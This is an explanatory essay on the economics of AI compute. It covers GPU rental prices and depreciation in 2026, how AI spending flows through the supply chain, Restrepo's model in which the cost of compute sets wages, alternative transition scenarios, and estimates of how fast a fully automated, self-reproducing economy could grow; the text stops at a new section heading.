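On 28 November 2026, a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and its successor, the B300, for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At $9.52 an hour, a B200 brings in about $67,000 a year. After running costs, that income would pay for the equipment and its share of the building in about fourteen months.

Most owners probably earn less than these market prices, which are for short rentals, because large customers sign cheaper contracts that run for years. Advertised rates can also be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's older H100, while the advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

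Rents have also swung sharply. In the first quarter of 2026 the B200's rent fell about 23% below its January level, and by October it had more than doubled from that level, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The November price implies that the low was probably between $3 and $3.50 an hour. That is below the $3.86 calculated above, so the same chip could have looked like a bad investment in March and an excellent one in November.

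Older chips gained too. Every chip model that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than a steady loss of value over six years would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Demand for AI had grown faster than the supply of chips, which outweighed obsolescence for a while.

High rents on older chips may not last. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the October list prices of Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips: $9.50 for a B300 and $5.40 for an H200 from the previous generation. The B300 costs about 1.8 times as much, but its rack version can run about eight times as much AI agent work as an H200, according to an Epoch AI model cited in a Russian report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The model may overstate the gap, since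 the newer chip reached only about half the predicted speed in a real test. But customers may also be renting H200s because better chips are scarce. If so, rents on old chips could fall sharply once supply catches up.

Owners would rarely switch off their old chips if rents fell. Once an owner has bought a B200, running it costs about 36 cents per rented hour, so it makes sense to accept any rent above that, even if it never recovers the purchase price.

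### Why a lead in compute has to be rebuilt

Chips fall behind in the most demanding work well before they stop being useful. Epoch AI puts the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier AI model trained on it at 3.9 years, for leading designs since Nvidia's V100. Growth in the total stock of chips matters even more. The combined computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

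Suppose a company owns 20% of the world's AI compute and stops buying. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the company's share falls to 7.7% after one year and 3% after two, even if none of its chips fail. To stay at 20%, it has to buy 1.6 times its existing compute each year. Although new chips give more computing per dollar, one year's purchases would still cost slightly more than its entire existing stock would have cost a year earlier.

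The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Sites used or owned by SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta have all held the record. To stay ahead, the owner of the best data centre of 2024 had to pay for another one almost at once, whereas a landowner can keep a good site for decades without doing anything.

Access to financing and new chips therefore matters more than past purchases. Asianet Newsable reported that SpaceX has secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its data centres, and that Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July against its installed chips and the payments its customers had contracted to make. The contracts matter because the chips alone are poor security for a loan. If they lose a third of their value each year, a lender who seizes them after three years gets less than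 a third of their original price.

An early lead in compute doesn't sustain itself the way an early lead in land can, but past investment still helps. Buildings and grid connections outlast several generations of chips, and a company that earned good profits on its last data centre can more easily pay for the next.

### Where a dollar spent on AI goes

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Its other costs slightly exceeded the remaining revenue, leaving an operating loss of $567 million.

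Suppose the 58 cents go to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, and that it charges just enough to cover its costs. If its costs are split as in the B200 example, about 46 cents would pay for the computing equipment, including interest, 6 cents for the building, 3 cents for operation and 2 cents for electricity. A provider that charges the high short-term rents of late 2026 keeps a good part of the 58 cents as profit.

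Much of the equipment money goes to the chip designer. According to Techflie, Bernstein estimated that 39% of data centre spending went on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. The manufacturer, almost always TSMC of Taiwan, received only 2.5–3%, or 6 to 8 cents of each dollar spent on GPUs, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Nvidia also pays for memory, packaging and research, but Epoch AI describes its margin as relatively high compared with those on some chips that other companies design for specific uses.

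According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e cost about $4,100 in late 2024 and had 93% of the computing power of an H100, which cost about $25,000. This comparison overstates the TPU's advantage, because the TPU has much less memory and its price excludes Google's own design work. Still, a sixfold price gap gives every large customer a reason to try designing its own chips. Shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI.

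High margins tend to go to whichever company in the chain is hardest to replace or slowest to expand, and which company that is can change. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, which helped memory makers raise prices. Cloud providers gained in 2026 when chips were short. The Tribune reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, which the company attributes mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity that cost much more than capacity under long contracts. In effect, part of Anthropic's profit went to the companies that rented it chips. Electricity suppliers receive only a small share of the money now, although limits on new power could increase it.

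Model companies also compete on price. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win customers, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. If several companies offer similar models, much of the benefit of cheaper computing goes to their customers.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet planned to spend a combined $745 billion in 2026, mainly on data centres, advanced chips and the electricity to run them, according to Financial Times figures from July cited in Fakti.bg's *Tech giants investments in AI exceed $1 trillion*. The four companies had spent $1.1 trillion since the AI boom began in 2023.

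Their commitments for later years are even larger. Together with Oracle, the four have committed more than $3 trillion ($1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases), according to Bloomberg figures in IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. This total includes some consumer hardware and content licences, but excludes existing leases and debt. Nearly half of Meta's commitments of more than $800 billion are for data centre leases that have not started yet, with payments lasting up to 30 years. A company with a 30-year lease may have to fill the same building with five or six generations of chips, or keep paying for space it can't use profitably.

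The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. The total capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than chip sales, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Agents work through long documents and records of what they have done so far, so their speed depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic. Nvidia's latest chips improved all three. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that Epoch AI expects the growth to slow, because it estimates that the next generation will improve on the B300 by a factor of about 2.2, compared with a factor of roughly eight from the H200 to the B300.

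Revenue is growing quickly too, from a much lower base. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, compared with $2.50 in the previous quarter. OpenAI also spends heavily on developing new models, so the loss doesn't show that it sells its current ones below cost.

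Anthropic's figures are more encouraging for investors. Its revenue grew 1,127% in a year while its computing costs grew 382%, which implies that each dollar spent on compute brought in about $1.72 of revenue, up from 67 cents. According to The Tribune, $94.3 billion of the company's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was a non-cash charge, caused mainly by a rise in Anthropic's own valuation.

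Together OpenAI and Anthropic earned about $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. The sum is rough because they have counted revenue differently. If 70% of the $745 billion went on computing equipment and 30% on buildings, then by the rental price formula the equipment would have to earn about $224 billion in its first year and the buildings $29 billion, before paying for electricity or staff. Even if the equipment lost only a sixth of its price each year, the total would be about $168 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to cover all of this, because the big technology companies also use the chips for search, advertising and thousands of other cloud customers. But AI revenue has to keep growing very fast for this year's spending to pay off, and next year's chips will compete for the same customers.

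### How capital can gain while its investors lose

Capital's share of income can rise even while investors in chips lose money. In an economy with $1,000 of annual income, workers might receive $600 and owners of capital $400. Some firms then replace workers who earn $100 with AI that costs the firms $50, and competition forces them to pass the saving on to customers. If those workers don't find other jobs, wages fall to $500 and capital income rises to $450, which raises capital's share from 40% to 47%. But if the chips cost their owners $60 a year in interest, lost value and running costs, the owners lose $10 a year.

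Depreciation makes the difference larger for chips than for longer-lasting capital. If $45 of that $60 is lost value, owners' net income has risen by only $5. Rognlie raised this gap between gross and net income in his criticism of Piketty. The cost of depreciation is easy to miss in company earnings. Nebius had adjusted earnings (EBITDA) of $236 million on revenue of $582 million in the second quarter of 2026, as Asianet Newsable reported, but this measure leaves out interest and depreciation, which are most of what a chip costs.

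Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, compare AI with the railways, electrification and the dot-com boom, when companies that had overspent went out of business before the technology paid off. The equipment can remain useful after the company that bought it fails. If the rent on a B200 fell to $2 an hour, an owner who had just paid $50,000 for the equipment could not cover its full cost. Somebody who bought it from a bankrupt owner for $15,000 could, because the total would be about $1.70 an hour. The original owner and its lenders would take the loss.

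However, an AI bust would leave less of value behind than a railway bust. Tracks are still usable if passenger numbers take ten years to grow, but most chips from 2026 will be nearly worthless by 2036. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value.

Investors already seem to distinguish between the success of AI and the success of the companies that own its hardware. Shares in chip-rental companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in autumn 2026 while chip rents were rising, Asianet Newsable reported, because investors doubted that such heavily indebted companies could earn enough. Krugman makes the related point that owners of capital in general are far from a single class with the same interests. Heavy losses among capital owners wouldn't necessarily protect workers. If chip owners compete on price until many of them fail, AI work becomes cheaper, and people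 who do the same work have to compete with that lower price.

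## How the price of compute would set wages

When AI can do somebody's job, an employer has no reason to pay that person more than the AI would cost. In Restrepo's model, where AI can do every job, wages stay above zero because compute that does one job can't do another at the same time. But in the basic version wages stop growing while output keeps growing as fast as compute, so compute's share of income approaches 100%.

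### Tasks and their cost in compute

The model divides all valuable work into tasks. People, compute or a mixture of the two can do each one:

work done on a task = human labour + (compute used on it ÷ α)

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour on that task. (In the earlier production function, α was the weight on capital.) If α is infinite, no amount of compute can do the task. Better algorithms lower α, while more and faster chips raise Q, the total amount of compute. Each person has skills for some tasks and not others. Output depends on how much of each task gets done, with *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling the amount of every task doubles output.

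Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that Q grows without limit. He distinguishes two kinds of work. *Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else become ever more valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and policing. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed in quantity while output grows, without its price rising out of control. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics, though he says the boundary will depend on what people want in the future.

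With these assumptions, compute eventually does every bottleneck task. If only people deliver bread, a shortage of drivers limits output, as in the earlier example of ovens and vans. Deliveries then become more valuable until it is profitable to use compute for them too. For supplementary tasks, the value of one more unit may never rise enough to make using compute profitable. People can then remain the only ones doing those tasks, but only because they do them for less than the compute would cost.

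### A town with ten workers

Suppose a town produces only delivered bread. Each loaf takes one unit of baking and one unit of delivery, and a person can do one unit of either in a day. Compute can also do both, but it takes 2 units of compute to bake a loaf and 8 to deliver it. A town with 1,000 units of compute a day can therefore make and deliver 100 loaves without anybody working.

Ten workers now join the town. A person who bakes saves 2 units of compute, enough for 0.2 of a loaf. A person who delivers saves 8 units, enough for 0.8 of a loaf, so all ten deliver. Together they save 80 units, and the town makes 108 loaves. The competitive wage is 0.8 of a loaf a day because that is how much each worker adds. Workers receive 8 of the 108 loaves, or 7.4% of income.

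If the town's compute grows tenfold, the town makes 1,008 loaves. The wage is still 0.8 of a loaf, but the labour share falls to 0.8%.

The same reasoning works with any number of tasks. When compute does some of every task, an hour of human work is worth exactly as much as the compute it replaces. We can therefore measure human work in units of compute and add it to Q. The economy divides this total among the tasks in the best proportions, and because of constant returns, doubling the total doubles output:

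output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of human skill)

A is the output that one more unit of compute brings, which is 0.1 of a loaf in the town. A person's compute-equivalent is the highest α among the tasks that he or she can do, because that is where the person saves the most compute. It follows that

wage = A × the worker's compute-equivalent

People who do only supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than this, because compute would replace them if they cost more. Restrepo concludes that such work could provide stable jobs but not growing wages.

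The plus sign in the output formula explains the title *We Won't be Missed*. If everybody stopped working, the town would still make 100 loaves instead of 108, whereas before AI it would have made none.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't reserve work for people

A common objection is that AI would specialise in what it does relatively best and leave the rest to people. In an example from Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, some amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The compute should go to engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at the doctor's work. Economists call this principle, that each producer does the work for which it gives up the least, *comparative advantage*.

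The conclusion is correct as long as those dollar values hold, but they depend on how much of each kind of work AI already does. If all new compute went into engineering, engineering would become plentiful while appointments remained limited by the number of human doctors. An extra hour of engineering would become less valuable and an extra appointment more valuable, until it was worth using AI to treat patients too. In *We Wont Be Missed*, his slides on the paper, Restrepo gives the example of an AI that makes only bread and leaves wine to people, which results in piles of bread and hardly any wine. In standard trade theory, too, a country much bigger than its trading partner can end up producing both goods, and its costs then determine their relative price.

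Comparative advantage does determine what people in the town do. They all deliver loaves, because compute is relatively expensive for that task. But ten people can deliver only ten loaves, so compute delivers the other 98, and the cost of those deliveries sets the wage.

Noahpinion also argues that the value of AI's best alternative use rises without limit as society gets richer, which would let wages rise too. That value doesn't rise in Restrepo's basic model. Ten times as much compute makes the town about ten times richer, but the supply of compute has grown as much as the demand for it, so each unit is worth the same as before. The argument could work if something limited the supply of compute while each unit became more productive. In the essay's newer introduction, Noahpinion likewise says that comparative advantage protects people's jobs if a limit applies to AI but not to people, such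 as a legal limit on data centres.

### How much compute would shrink the labour share

Once compute does every bottleneck task, human compute as a fraction of all compute sets an upper limit on the labour share:

labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power to calculate a limit on the labour share. If each of 8 billion people is equivalent to 10^16 operations per second, human compute totals 8 × 10^25 operations per second. When machine compute reaches the same level, the labour share can be at most 50%. When machine compute is 100 times as large, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%.

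Machines are still far from that level. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If the total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it is now about 52 million H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in AI, so machine compute is around 5 × 10^22 operations per second, less than a thousandth of human compute.

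Restrepo gives the range for one brain as 10^16 to 10^18 in one passage and 10^15 to 10^18 in another. But the brain is only a stand-in for α, and an AI may do a job with much less computing than a brain, as a calculator does. The table therefore includes 10^13, the top of a range that Bara (2025) gives for language models in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. The dates assume that machine compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. The last column uses the $2.74 an hour that customers paid for an H100 in October 2026.

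| Operations per second to replace one person | Years until the limit is 50% | Years until the limit is 1% | Cost of that compute per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.5 | 5.3 | $0.03 |
| 10^15 | 5.3 | 10.1 | $2.74 |
| 10^16 | 7.7 | 12.5 | $27 |
| 10^18 | 12.5 | 17.3 | $2,740 |

The brain estimate affects the dates much less than it affects the wages. An estimate a hundred thousand times higher raises the most an employer would pay by the same factor, but delays the 1% limit by only twelve years because growth is so fast. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the 10^16 case would take about 17 years to reach 1% instead of 12.5.

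These are not forecasts of the labour share, because the limit doesn't apply until AI can do every bottleneck task, and today's rents reflect a shortage of chips. Counting all 8 billion people as working 24 hours a day also exaggerates the supply of human work. If half of them work 2,000 hours a year, human compute is about an eighth as large and each date comes roughly two years earlier.

Machines' capacity to produce text is already closer to humanity's than the brain estimates suggest. Epoch AI calculates that the chips of late 2025 could have produced 0.5 to 20 billion *tokens*, or word fragments, per second with a model like Kimi K2.6. That is 0.06 to 2.5 tokens per second for each person on Earth, compared with about three for someone speaking at a normal pace.

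*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mistakenly gives 10^18 as the computing power of all human brains combined. In Restrepo's paper, that is the top estimate for a single brain. If the article's number were right, machines would already have about 50,000 times as much computing power as humanity.

### Higher wages with a smaller share

A labour share near zero doesn't imply low wages. Before the town had AI, five people baked and five delivered, so they made five loaves a day and earned half a loaf each. With AI, they each earn 0.8 of a loaf a day.

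Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would without AI. If a representative sample of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much as they did before AI. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages, since wages equal what workers add. If the workers produced more in the zone than they earn outside it, the move would raise total output, but a competitive economy already maximizes output. Average wages must therefore be at least as high as before AI. The argument fails if production also needs land or other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy.

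Workers gain through comparative advantage, when some of their tasks take AI more compute than others and they can move to those tasks. If baking and delivery each took 5 units of compute, a loaf would still need 10, but a worker could save only 5 units and would earn half a loaf, as before AI. If five of the townspeople can only bake and the other five can only deliver, the bakers earn 0.2 of a loaf and the deliverers 0.8. The average is the same as before AI, but the bakers have lost more than half their pay.

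The argument also compares an economy with AI to one with no computing at all. In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that workers may not gain when the starting point is today's partly automated economy. For example, suppose the town's compute can already bake bread but can't deliver it. All ten people deliver, the town makes ten loaves, and most of its compute sits idle. Deliveries are so scarce that workers earn a whole loaf each. Once AI can also deliver, output rises from 10 loaves to 108, but the wage falls from 1 loaf to 0.8.

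Wages can keep growing if AI also improves technology. In an extension of his model, Restrepo lets compute do scientific research, which raises the output from every unit of compute. Technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, technology grows 10% and output 30%. Wages in production also grow 10% a year, because the compute that a worker saves can produce more. Restrepo emphasises that wages lose their connection to output, and the labour share still tends to zero even though wages keep rising.

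### What better algorithms do to wages

Better algorithms don't change wages if they reduce α by the same proportion for every task, even though each worker then saves less compute. Suppose better software halves the compute the town needs per loaf, to 1 unit for baking and 4 for delivery. A worker who delivers now saves 4 units instead of 8, but a loaf takes 5 units instead of 10, so the saving is still worth 0.8 of a loaf. Output rises to 208 loaves, all of the increase goes to the owners of compute, and the labour share falls from 7.4% to 3.8%.

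A worker loses when AI improves at that worker's task alone. If the compute needed for delivery falls from 8 units to 4 while baking stays at 2, a loaf costs 6 units and the wage for deliveries falls to 0.67 of a loaf. Someone who can only bake gains, because the 2 units a baker saves now buy a third of a loaf instead of a fifth. A worker's pay therefore depends on how fast AI improves at that person's best task compared with producing everything else people buy.

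### The path to full automation

Wages during the transition depend on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, many tasks that AI can do are not yet worth automating. Restrepo finds that total wages then rise continuously, although the pay of workers in a task that AI is taking over declines for a while as they gradually move to other work. If algorithms are the obstacle and compute is plentiful, AI takes over each task as soon as it can do it. Wages can then jump up or down, and a worker's pay drops at once when AI learns the last task within their skills. Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the second case, but the high chip rents of late 2026 are evidence that compute is also scarce.

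Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this period in more detail. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. Either machines or people can do tasks below that limit, but only people can do those above it. Each new round of automation raises output, which tends to raise wages, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks and spreads the existing machines over more tasks, which tends to lower wages. Investment in more machines helps workers because it makes human work scarcer relative to machine work.

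Wages can therefore collapse while people are still needed for some tasks. In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital per unit of labour, and tasks are strong complements. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. By then, there are more workers than the remaining human-only tasks need, so some people do tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

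Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all starting with machines able to do 61% of tasks and a labour share of 66%:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so never all | Grow at about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
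| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Their numbers imply that wages fall by about 64%, from 1.40 to 0.50, when machines can do everything. People in their model would also earn 0.50 with no automation at all. This agrees with Restrepo's result that workers can't end up below the level of an economy without machines, but people used to earning 1.40 would still earn much less. Machines in this model are equally good at every task they can do, so once they can do everything, workers gain nothing from specialising, unlike the people in the town who moved to deliveries.

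When some tasks always remain human, the outcome depends on the race between automation and investment. With the parameters in these simulations, capital can grow at up to 18% a year in the long run. If machines learn 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2%. At 9% they grow by 18%, the fastest possible rate. At 15% they grow by only 6%, because investment can't keep up, and above 18% they stop growing. (In the middle range, the paper states that the labour share approaches one, but its own growth rates imply that it approaches zero, since output grows faster than wages.)

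The same result suggests that a government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the baseline scenario, doing so from year 14 could keep wages growing exponentially. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of what it could have produced.

Korinek and Suh also consider a sudden advance that makes many tasks suitable for AI before anyone has built the compute to do them. Compute then earns very high returns, and each new batch of chips lowers wages. Once there are enough chips to replace all the workers in those tasks, further investment raises wages in the remaining tasks, while the return on compute falls towards that on other capital. The chip shortage of 2026 fits the early part of this pattern, which would make today's rents a poor guide to what compute will earn later.

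They disagree with Restrepo about what happens when AI does research. In their model, the economy can turn extra output into more capital, which does more research and raises output again, so output and wages can grow faster and faster. Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, which rules out this acceleration.

### A physical task that AI can't do

All of Restrepo's results depend on α becoming finite for every bottleneck task. Bara questions this for physical work, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, often take much more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics.

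Suppose output depends on mental and physical work in this way:

output = (mental work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

Here, β is the weight on physical work, not the difficulty of finding ideas. If compute does all the mental work but can never do the physical work, the labour share settles at β instead of zero. With a β of 0.5, workers keep half of all income however much compute there is. Their wages also grow with output, because more mental work makes each hour of physical work more valuable. But the economy grows more slowly. If the workforce stays the same size and compute grows 20% a year, output grows 10%.

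The share is constant because this formula sets σ between mental and physical work at 1. With a lower σ, the labour share would approach 100%, but growth would eventually stop. With a higher σ, the labour share would still fall towards zero.

Even a very high α does not protect labour permanently. Bara illustrates this with an economy in which compute takes over mental work after 11.5 years, cutting the labour share from 100% to 50%, and physical work after 92 years, cutting it to zero. The 92 years are not a sensible estimate, because the example starts with 10^22 operations per *year*, which is Bara's figure for the world's AI compute per *second*. At 10^22 per second, chips perform about 3 × 10^29 operations a year and could take over physical work in about six years. The example also has only about 500,000 workers, and a larger workforce would take longer to replace.

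An infinite α is hard to defend for most physical work, since people do it with brains of finite computing power. Slow progress in robots, or laws that reserve some work for people, could still keep humans doing bottleneck work for a long time. During that time, wages would rise for the people who could do that work, and workers whom AI had replaced elsewhere would try to move into it.

Thompson and colleagues raise a different problem with the premise. They argue that nobody would accept a machine in place of a human athlete, because audiences pay to see human effort. They accept that this needn't stop growth, which requires AI to do only enough tasks for output to keep expanding. Restrepo replies that sports and arts would compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even an art form everybody treasured would bring rising wages to only a few people.

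### Whether compute would keep growing

Thompson and colleagues also doubt the assumption of constant returns, under which the value of compute stays the same as the economy grows. Scarce materials could make each extra unit of compute less productive. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. If these are relatively hard for AI to provide, the workers who provide them could earn more than the model predicts.

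Thompson and colleagues' most practical objection concerns the supply of compute, which Restrepo takes as given. What a dollar buys in ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have recently improved much faster, but they face the same physical limits. Without further gains in chips or algorithms, twice as much AI work would cost about twice as much, and people would remain cheaper for many tasks that AI could do. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision that estimated people would stay cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If firms stopped adding compute because people were cheaper, total compute would level off and the labour share would stay above zero.

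Restrepo's argument therefore requires a steady supply of new machines, which the town example assumes. Someone has to build the chips, data centres and power plants, and as long as that work depends on people, it is itself a bottleneck on how fast compute can grow.

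## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Building chips, data centres and power plants takes workers, who cannot be manufactured as machines can. If machines did all of this work, including making more robots, the size of the workforce would no longer limit how many machines are useful. The main estimates suggest that physical output could then double every year or two instead of every few decades. The robots of 2026 are still far from able to do all this.

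### One worker for every machine

Suppose a country has 100 machines and 100 workers, and each machine needs one worker. They can build 80 new machines a year. Ten machines wear out each year, so the country builds ten replacements. It could build 70 more, but nobody would be free to run them, so it makes cars and fridges instead. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks real economies behave much the same way. According to his paper *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital.

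If the country can also build robots to run the machines, all 70 extra machines are useful, and next year it can build even more. *Self-reproducing capital* is a group of machines that together can make more of every machine in the group without human labour. One factory can make motors, another chips, and a third the robots that staff all three, so no single robot has to copy itself.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research instead of production would speed up the change but may not cause it by itself. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* warns that new bottlenecks could appear soon after AI replaces human labour and removes the limit of a fixed workforce.

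### The growth equation

The simplest model has one kind of machine:

growth rate = new machines per machine per year − fraction that wears out

or g = b − d. In the example, g = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles in ln 2 ÷ g, or 0.69 ÷ 0.7, which is about one year.

A few changes make the example more realistic. Building a robot for each machine takes up some capacity. If a robot takes a quarter as much work to build as a machine, the country can make only 0.64 machine-and-robot pairs a year for each pair it has. Consumers also want some of the output, and worn-out machines still need replacing, so giving consumers half the output cuts growth by more than half. Finally, factories take time to build. With a delay of τ years between making a machine and putting it to work, the equation becomes

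g = b × e^(−gτ) − d

| Change to the example | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Each machine needs a robot | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| Half-year delay | 0.52 | 1.3 years |
| Two-year delay | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Half of output goes to consumers | 0.30 | 2.3 years |

Long delays also reduce how much better machines add to growth. If each machine could make 1.6 new ones a year instead of 0.8, the growth rate would rise from 0.7 to 1.5 without a delay, but only from 0.32 to 0.49 with a two-year delay.

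Unlike the return on capital in the earlier examples, b stays at 0.8 however many machines there are, until something else, such as energy or land, runs short. Accumulation would continue even if AI hardware had to earn 33% a year, as Albrecht thought it might.

### Von Neumann's method for many industries

A real economy needs thousands of different machines and materials, and the slowest industry can hold back the rest. Suppose a machine can either assemble two new machines a year or smelt four tonnes of steel a year, and each new machine contains three tonnes of steel. Building one machine a year then takes half a machine for assembly and three-quarters of a machine for steel, or 1.25 machines in total. Each existing machine therefore adds 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 machines a year, compared with two if the steel were already available.

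The country gets this result only if it divides its machines correctly between assembly and smelting. With 40 machines assembling and 60 smelting, it makes 80 new machines and exactly the 240 tonnes of steel they need. With 10 assembling and 90 smelting, it makes only 20 new machines and far more steel than they need.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest-growing mix for any number of industries. In matrix notation, his condition for steady growth is

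x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services used up, such as the steel in a car, D gives the equipment that must be replaced each year, and B gives the total equipment needed. So Ax is what production uses up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the same rate, g. Together these take up all output, leaving nothing for consumers. The solution gives the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

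In the two-industry example, the country must make three tonnes of steel for every machine, and its new machines must replace worn-out ones and allow for growth in both industries. If it makes m machines and s tonnes of steel a year, then s = 3m and m = (g + 0.1) × (0.5m + 0.25s). Substituting 3m for s gives g = 0.7, as before.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder applied this method to the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of these industries and adds two, for robots and compute. He combined the tables with official data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

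His headline result is that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. The technical study also shows how the doubling time, in years, changes as Binder adds one cost after another:

| Costs included | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
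|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus robots and compute | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks robot factories would fall between the last two columns. The 20-month figure is roughly double the 0.9 years for round-the-clock shifts, so it seems to leave out construction delays. Including delays, costlier mining and consumption raises the figure for those shifts to 2.2 years.

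Robots and compute add little to the doubling time because they would make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. This depends on both being cheap. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body replaces about four workers, because it works nearly all the time, and that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second. His essay says that making both ten times as expensive has an insignificant effect, but in the technical study it raises the doubling time at today's operating hours from 1.2 years to 2.1. Restrepo's range for the brain goes up to 10^18, a thousand times Binder's figure. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that growth could slow substantially if compute costs were a thousand times higher than he assumes, though he expects them to fall quickly.

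The estimate is conservative in one respect, because it assumes no new technology beyond what full automation requires. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save labour. In 1947 American industry used more workers and less capital for the same output, and Binder calculates that the economy of that time could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast if its labour had been free. Cheap robots would make some of those older methods attractive again. Offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments would also be unnecessary. Allowing for such changes, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives doubling times of four to eight months. Part of that gain depends on the assumption, as much political as technical, that AI removes all the time spent on permits and other regulation.

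Binder found similar rates for most of the 18 industrial countries he checked, so the basic result isn't peculiar to the United States. But the tables describe an economy run by people. The growth rates calculated from them assume that robots could use the same production methods, which the tables can't show.

### Starting from today's economy

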